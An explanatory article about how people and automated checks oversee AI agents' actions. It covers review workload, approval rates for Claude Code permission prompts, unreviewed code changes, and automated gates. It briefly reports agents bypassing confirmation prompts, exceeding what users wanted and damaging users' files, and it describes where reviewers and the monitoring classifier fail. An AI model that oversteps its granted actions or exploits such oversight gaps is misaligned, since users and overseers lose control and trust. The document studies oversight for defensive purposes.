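In Studio, the user has the authority to approve a release, so nobody outside the project has to agree. Agents run under the user's identity, which makes the user accountable for their jobs. However, as with the inherited permissions at Amazon, the job scheduler would not stop an agent that bypassed the confirmation prompt.

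Thareja and colleagues have not moved any of the guarded actions to autopilot, because they first want evidence that agents can perform them reliably without correction. Studio can ask users whether an agent's repair worked, but it had not yet collected any answers for evaluation. Its users have mostly been its developers and collaborators who know the underlying software, so the published cases don't show how carefully other scientists would read the prompts.

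### Four hundred actions a day

Suppose a company's agents propose 400 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to review each one. That is 20 hours of review a day. If a reviewer can concentrate for five hours a day, the company needs four reviewers. With only one, 300 proposals would be left over on the first day and 1,500 by the end of the working week, and many would be out of date before anyone read them. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents, limits how many actions can be on hold in a session and requires the system to refuse new ones once that limit is reached.

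Reviewers can keep up by reading less. Hossain and colleagues found that volunteers shown a short prompt took a median of 16.3 seconds to decide on a request. At that rate, one person could approve or reject all 400 actions in under two hours. But with that prompt, the volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

The table compares three ways to reduce the work. It assumes that 5 per cent of the actions are irreversible.

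| Method | Review time per day | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 20, with 15 minutes for each batch | 5 hours | Close reading, since each action gets 45 seconds |
| A random 10 per cent | 2 hours | The chance to stop most individual errors |
| Irreversible actions only | 1 hour | Human review of everything else |

Batching works best when the actions have the same purpose, such as 20 refunds for one cancelled concert, because the reviewer can then look for any that differ. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a related approach, in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. But a plan may not specify every action exactly, and the agent may have to change it while working. Submitting a workflow in Studio is also a kind of batch approval, since one confirmation can start 350 jobs.

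Sampling is better at finding repeated errors than isolated ones. If each action has a 10 per cent chance of review, a single bad action will usually get through. If the agent makes the same mistake ten times, a reviewer has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing it at least once. Sampling also lets the company estimate how often its agents make mistakes, which it needs to know before it can relax any other check.

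Reserving review for irreversible actions focuses people's attention where mistakes do the most harm, but someone has to classify the actions correctly. paddo lists actions that companies can't simply undo, including sending emails, releasing mobile apps and making some changes to a database's structure. Many small, reversible actions can also add up to serious harm. If an agent wrongly changes 380 customer records, finding them all may be hard even if each one is easy to restore.

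The company could combine two of these methods by reviewing all 20 irreversible actions and a tenth of the other 380. Those 58 reviews would take just under three hours. For destructive actions, such as deleting data, UT Austin recommends approval from two people or an emergency procedure. The second approvals would add at most an hour. A rule that only senior engineers may approve AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denied introducing, would give all of this work to the people with the least spare time.

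### How carefully people read permission prompts

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93 per cent. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve about 97 per cent of requests if that many were safe. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they examine plans more closely, although they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

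In an experiment, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

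The testers blocked only six commands that the automated check allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, an improvement of about half a percentage point, but it would have interrupted every user throughout the session.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer protecting a company's live database might read more carefully than they did. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, though not what the study measured. Anthropic sells the product that contains the automated check, and it published the results when it made that check the default for many users.

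Other studies suggest why people stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, for instance by showing a command without its effect on their files. Some reports fell into both groups. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool shouldn't treat them as permission to approve similar actions in future.

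Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by their 750th session. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be replacing approval of each step with general supervision, which works for an edit they can reverse but comes too late for an email that has already been sent.

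### Changes that nobody reviews

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) is based on records from software tools rather than developer surveys. Faros, which sells software for analysing engineering work, studied 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams over about two years. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Changes merged into the main code without review by either a person or an agent rose by 31.3 per cent. The median time a change spent in review rose by 441.5 per cent, so teams seem to have had trouble keeping up with reviews.

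Faros doesn't give the starting level of unreviewed changes. An increase of 31.3 per cent would turn 10 per cent of changes into about 13 per cent, or 40 per cent into more than 52 per cent. It is also unclear whether the increase is in the number of unreviewed changes or in their share of the total. Developers merged 16.2 per cent more changes at high AI use, so if the figure is a count per developer, the unreviewed share rose by only about 13 per cent.

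Incidents per merged change more than tripled in the same comparison, but that doesn't show that missing reviews caused the increase. As paddo points out, the data don't link each change to its later failures. AI agents opened fewer than 1 per cent of the changes, so the results mainly describe developers who use AI tools.

In a small sample of 268 merged changes by agents, 54.5 per cent had no human reviewer. The sample comes from Amplifying, a website that tracks agents' contributions to public projects on GitHub, and covers only projects that belonged to an organization or had at least ten stars. A company that sells software to hospitals may review changes very differently.

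In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports on a survey of companies by the technology publication VentureBeat. In August 2026, 32 per cent of organizations that used autonomous agents already allowed some production changes on automated evaluation alone, and another 24 per cent were preparing to allow them within a year. Together these groups made up 56 per cent, down from 75 per cent in July. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

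These figures are weak evidence of a change in the wider market. VentureBeat surveyed different, self-selected groups each month. Of its 140 respondents in August, about 118 worked at organizations that used autonomous agents. Even with a random sample of 118, the 56 per cent would have a margin of error of about nine points. The August group also included more people with the final say over AI purchases, although the figure fell among them too, from 88 to 61 per cent.

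The July figure may also have been unusually high. Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* reports that 66 per cent of 157 respondents in June allowed or planned such changes. If the three surveys are comparable, support rose by nine points in a month and then fell by 19, and at least part of that swing looks like variation between samples. Plumb notes that the survey doesn't establish why the companies became more cautious.

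### The case for automated gates

An automated check applies the same rule to the four-hundredth action as to the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' blocking rate fell as the session went on, but the automated check's did not. The check also works at night, so actions don't queue until morning. Where reviewers approve nearly everything they see, removing them loses little protection. DORA's surveys found no evidence that formal outside approval reduced failures.

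Large companies already depend on automated gates. paddo reports that the payments company Stripe made 5,978 releases to its payment systems in one year and automatically reversed 1,100 that failed a check. That is more than 16 releases a day, too many for a committee to watch so closely. Stripe didn't say how many of the reversals were false alarms.

Claude Code's automated check is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for a dangerous action. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of them. At that rate, 400 actions a day would lead to one or two mistaken refusals.

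The same version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" a proposed change, for instance, does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. An exact approval tied to a digest would avoid this problem, because the system would compare two values instead of interpreting what the user meant.

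Automated checks can also repeat the same mistake many times. A check that wrongly treats one kind of deletion as harmless may allow every deletion of that kind. To limit repeated attempts, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. AI systems can also fail after passing tests. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61 per cent of respondents whose organizations tested AI systems before deployment said at least one had passed and then failed a customer within the past year.

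Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but its experiment suggests that an ordinary approval prompt may not be enough for that review. A release manager who reads one change ticket a day, with the test results attached, may do much better than a tester facing a fifty-first prompt, but the experiment didn't compare them. A company could test its release manager by adding proposals it knows are faulty to the queue, with execution disabled, and counting how many the manager rejects.
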